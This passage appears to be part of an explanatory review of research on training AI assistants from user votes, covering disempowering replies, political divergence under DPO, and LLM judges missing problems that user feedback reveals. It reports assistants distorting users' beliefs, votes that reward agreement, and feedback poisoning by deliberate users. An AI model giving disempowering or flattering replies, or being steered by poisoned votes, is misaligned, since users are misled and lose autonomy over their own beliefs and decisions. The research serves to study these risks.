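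Claude Opus 4.5 classified rated conversations collected to study trends. The conversations it classified as having moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up votes than the average for all rated conversations. This was true for false beliefs, moral judgements and personal decisions, and reportedly across subjects.

They also looked for signs of actual harm. When a conversation showed that a user had adopted a false belief, thumbs-up votes were still more common than average. When it showed that a user had acted against their own values, they were much less common. A likely reason is that people can't object to a false belief while they still hold it, as they can to a decision they regret. However, the low ratings for regretted decisions are less informative than they seem, because the researchers found those cases partly by looking for expressions of regret.

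The comparison is also between different conversations, so it doesn't show how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Some users may have approved of a well-written message rather than of handing over the decision. Users may also be more likely to vote in some kinds of conversation than others, such as one about a marriage versus one about a spreadsheet.

In the study's random sample of Claude conversations, rated or not, about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. Moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Most of the votes in an overall approval score concern other matters, so a change in these cases would barely affect it.

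The researchers didn't train a model on the votes, but they tested whether an existing reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, would encourage disempowering ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, and the reward model chose the best from groups of different sizes. Choosing from a larger group gives the reward model more influence, but it didn't change the rate of disempowering replies by much. This reward model therefore didn't show the strong preference for such replies that the raw votes suggest, though it didn't protect users from them either.

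### When each model learns from its own audience

The effect of votes also depends on which users choose each assistant. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) propose that if conservatives and liberals prefer different assistants, and each assistant learns from its own users, the assistants may diverge politically and attract even more divided audiences.

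The researchers cite an earlier experiment that provides some evidence for the first step. In it, 1,884 people in the United States compared four AI systems and then chose one, with payment for accurate answers. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was about 10 percentage points in the first task and 20 in a later one.

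To test the second step, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on simulated votes. One copy in each pair learned from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse. The votes came from opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center. For each of 500 questions, the model wrote eight answers, and a simulated voter preferred the answer most popular in their party to the least popular one. The researchers trained the models on these choices with DPO, then asked them 160 new questions on which the parties disagreed strongly:

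| Model | Share of new questions that the two copies answered differently |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) | 40.9% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS (20 billion) | 20.6% |

These are averages over five training runs for each model. The researchers did not train pairs on the same mix of voters for comparison, so some of the differences may come from randomness in training. But the average difference was in the expected political direction in all 15 runs, which would rarely happen by chance. Qwen's copies also differed on subjects that the researchers had left out of training, while the effect on the other two models was weaker and less consistent.

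Adding voters to each audience made the copies differ more. In a test with an even smaller Qwen model, the share of new questions that the copies answered differently rose from 20.6% to 32.9% when the number of simulated voters per question increased from 10 to 50. The questions and the mix of parties stayed the same. Mixing the audiences reduced the share, from 31.9% when each copy learned only from its own audience to 16.9% when half of the votes came from the whole population and 3.8% when all of them did. Each figure comes from a single training run.

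The design exaggerates the effect in several ways, mostly on purpose. An audience that is 90% from one party is far more one-sided than the gaps of 10 to 20 points in people's choices suggest. With gentler training, the copies of Qwen and Mistral differed on only 3% to 4% of questions. The simulated voters were also more uniform than real ones, because every simulated Democrat preferred the answer that more Democrats chose in the survey, even if the split was 55% to 45%.

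Nobody has tested the last step, in which users notice the new differences and switch assistants because of them, but Törnberg and colleagues simulated it with 5,000 users and four AI models. The models diverged only when users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to their audiences. Pooling the votes largely prevented this. A single company could pool votes across its own products, but rival companies would need to cooperate, and somebody would have to decide whose preferences the pool should represent.

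Experiments have shown that a single user's votes can change what a model tells everyone. Researchers call this feedback poisoning when the user does it deliberately. Williams and colleagues list it among the reasons votes may reward harmful behaviour, along with short-sightedness and a liking for agreement. Poisoning is harder to notice than vote rigging on a leaderboard because a changed reply doesn't come with a public score. A company that trains on votes therefore has good reason to limit how much any one account can contribute and to check the new model's answers against something other than votes.

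### What users know and model judges miss

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) presents evidence that a developer who tried to avoid these problems by replacing users' feedback with a capable language model's judgments would lose information.

They took good answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had a language model plant an error in each. It did this in four ways, such as reversing cause and effect or leaving out an essential detail, which produced 2,000 faulty answers. Two other models then tried to improve the answers, with different amounts of simulated feedback. Another language model, which knew the right correction, checked whether the error was gone:

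| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| There is a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

(Another passage in the paper gives 42.7% and 77.9% for Qwen3-8B without feedback and with full feedback, but the improvement is similar.)

The second row, a bare statement that something was wrong, is the closest to a thumbs-down. It helped the weaker model by 10 percentage points and the stronger one by 3. The smaller gain is uncertain because the researchers tested it on only 400 answers per model. The statement was also always true, since every answer contained an error, whereas a user who gives a thumbs-down may be mistaken. Most of the benefit came from explanations, which a thumbs-down button can't record.

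Feedback also helped in real conversations. The researchers collected 1,000 cases in which a user complained in a message, and had the same two models revise the replies. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the problems with the complaint and 70% without it. Qwen3-8B resolved 53% with it and 26% without it.

Next, the researchers asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose the better of two revisions without showing it the user's complaint. In the cases they examined, only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, so a good judge should have chosen it every time. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, the judge picked that revision in 54.6% of cases with planted errors and 34% of cases from real conversations. In the rest, it chose the revision that still had the problem or declared a tie.

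The judge did better on the weaker model's revisions, choosing correctly in 80.9% of cases with planted errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro often found it easy to recognise problems that Qwen3-8B couldn't solve alone, but had more difficulty with those that Gemini 3 Flash couldn't solve. The researchers conclude that a model tends to misjudge the problems it can't fix without help. This would make users' feedback most valuable on the problems that automatic judges are most likely to get wrong.

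It may also explain why an earlier study, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found such feedback noisy and of limited use for improving replies. That study used a reward model to compare revisions made with and without feedback. If the reward model had the same blind spots as the judge, it would have undervalued the revisions that feedback improved.

The evidence is stronger for planted errors than for real conversations. People who checked the automatic verdicts on whether a problem had been fixed agreed with them closely for planted errors (0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but only weakly for real complaints (0.24). The models also used the feedback to revise individual answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training but did not test that.

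The study also shows how much information a vote leaves out. Before the test on real conversations, another model sorted the users' complaints by whether a correction would help everyone who asked the same question. Only 47.9% of the complaints met that criterion. The others reflected what one person wanted. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then explain that it should have been vegan. A thumbs-down from that user would look the same in the log as one from someone whose recipe contained a dangerous mistake.
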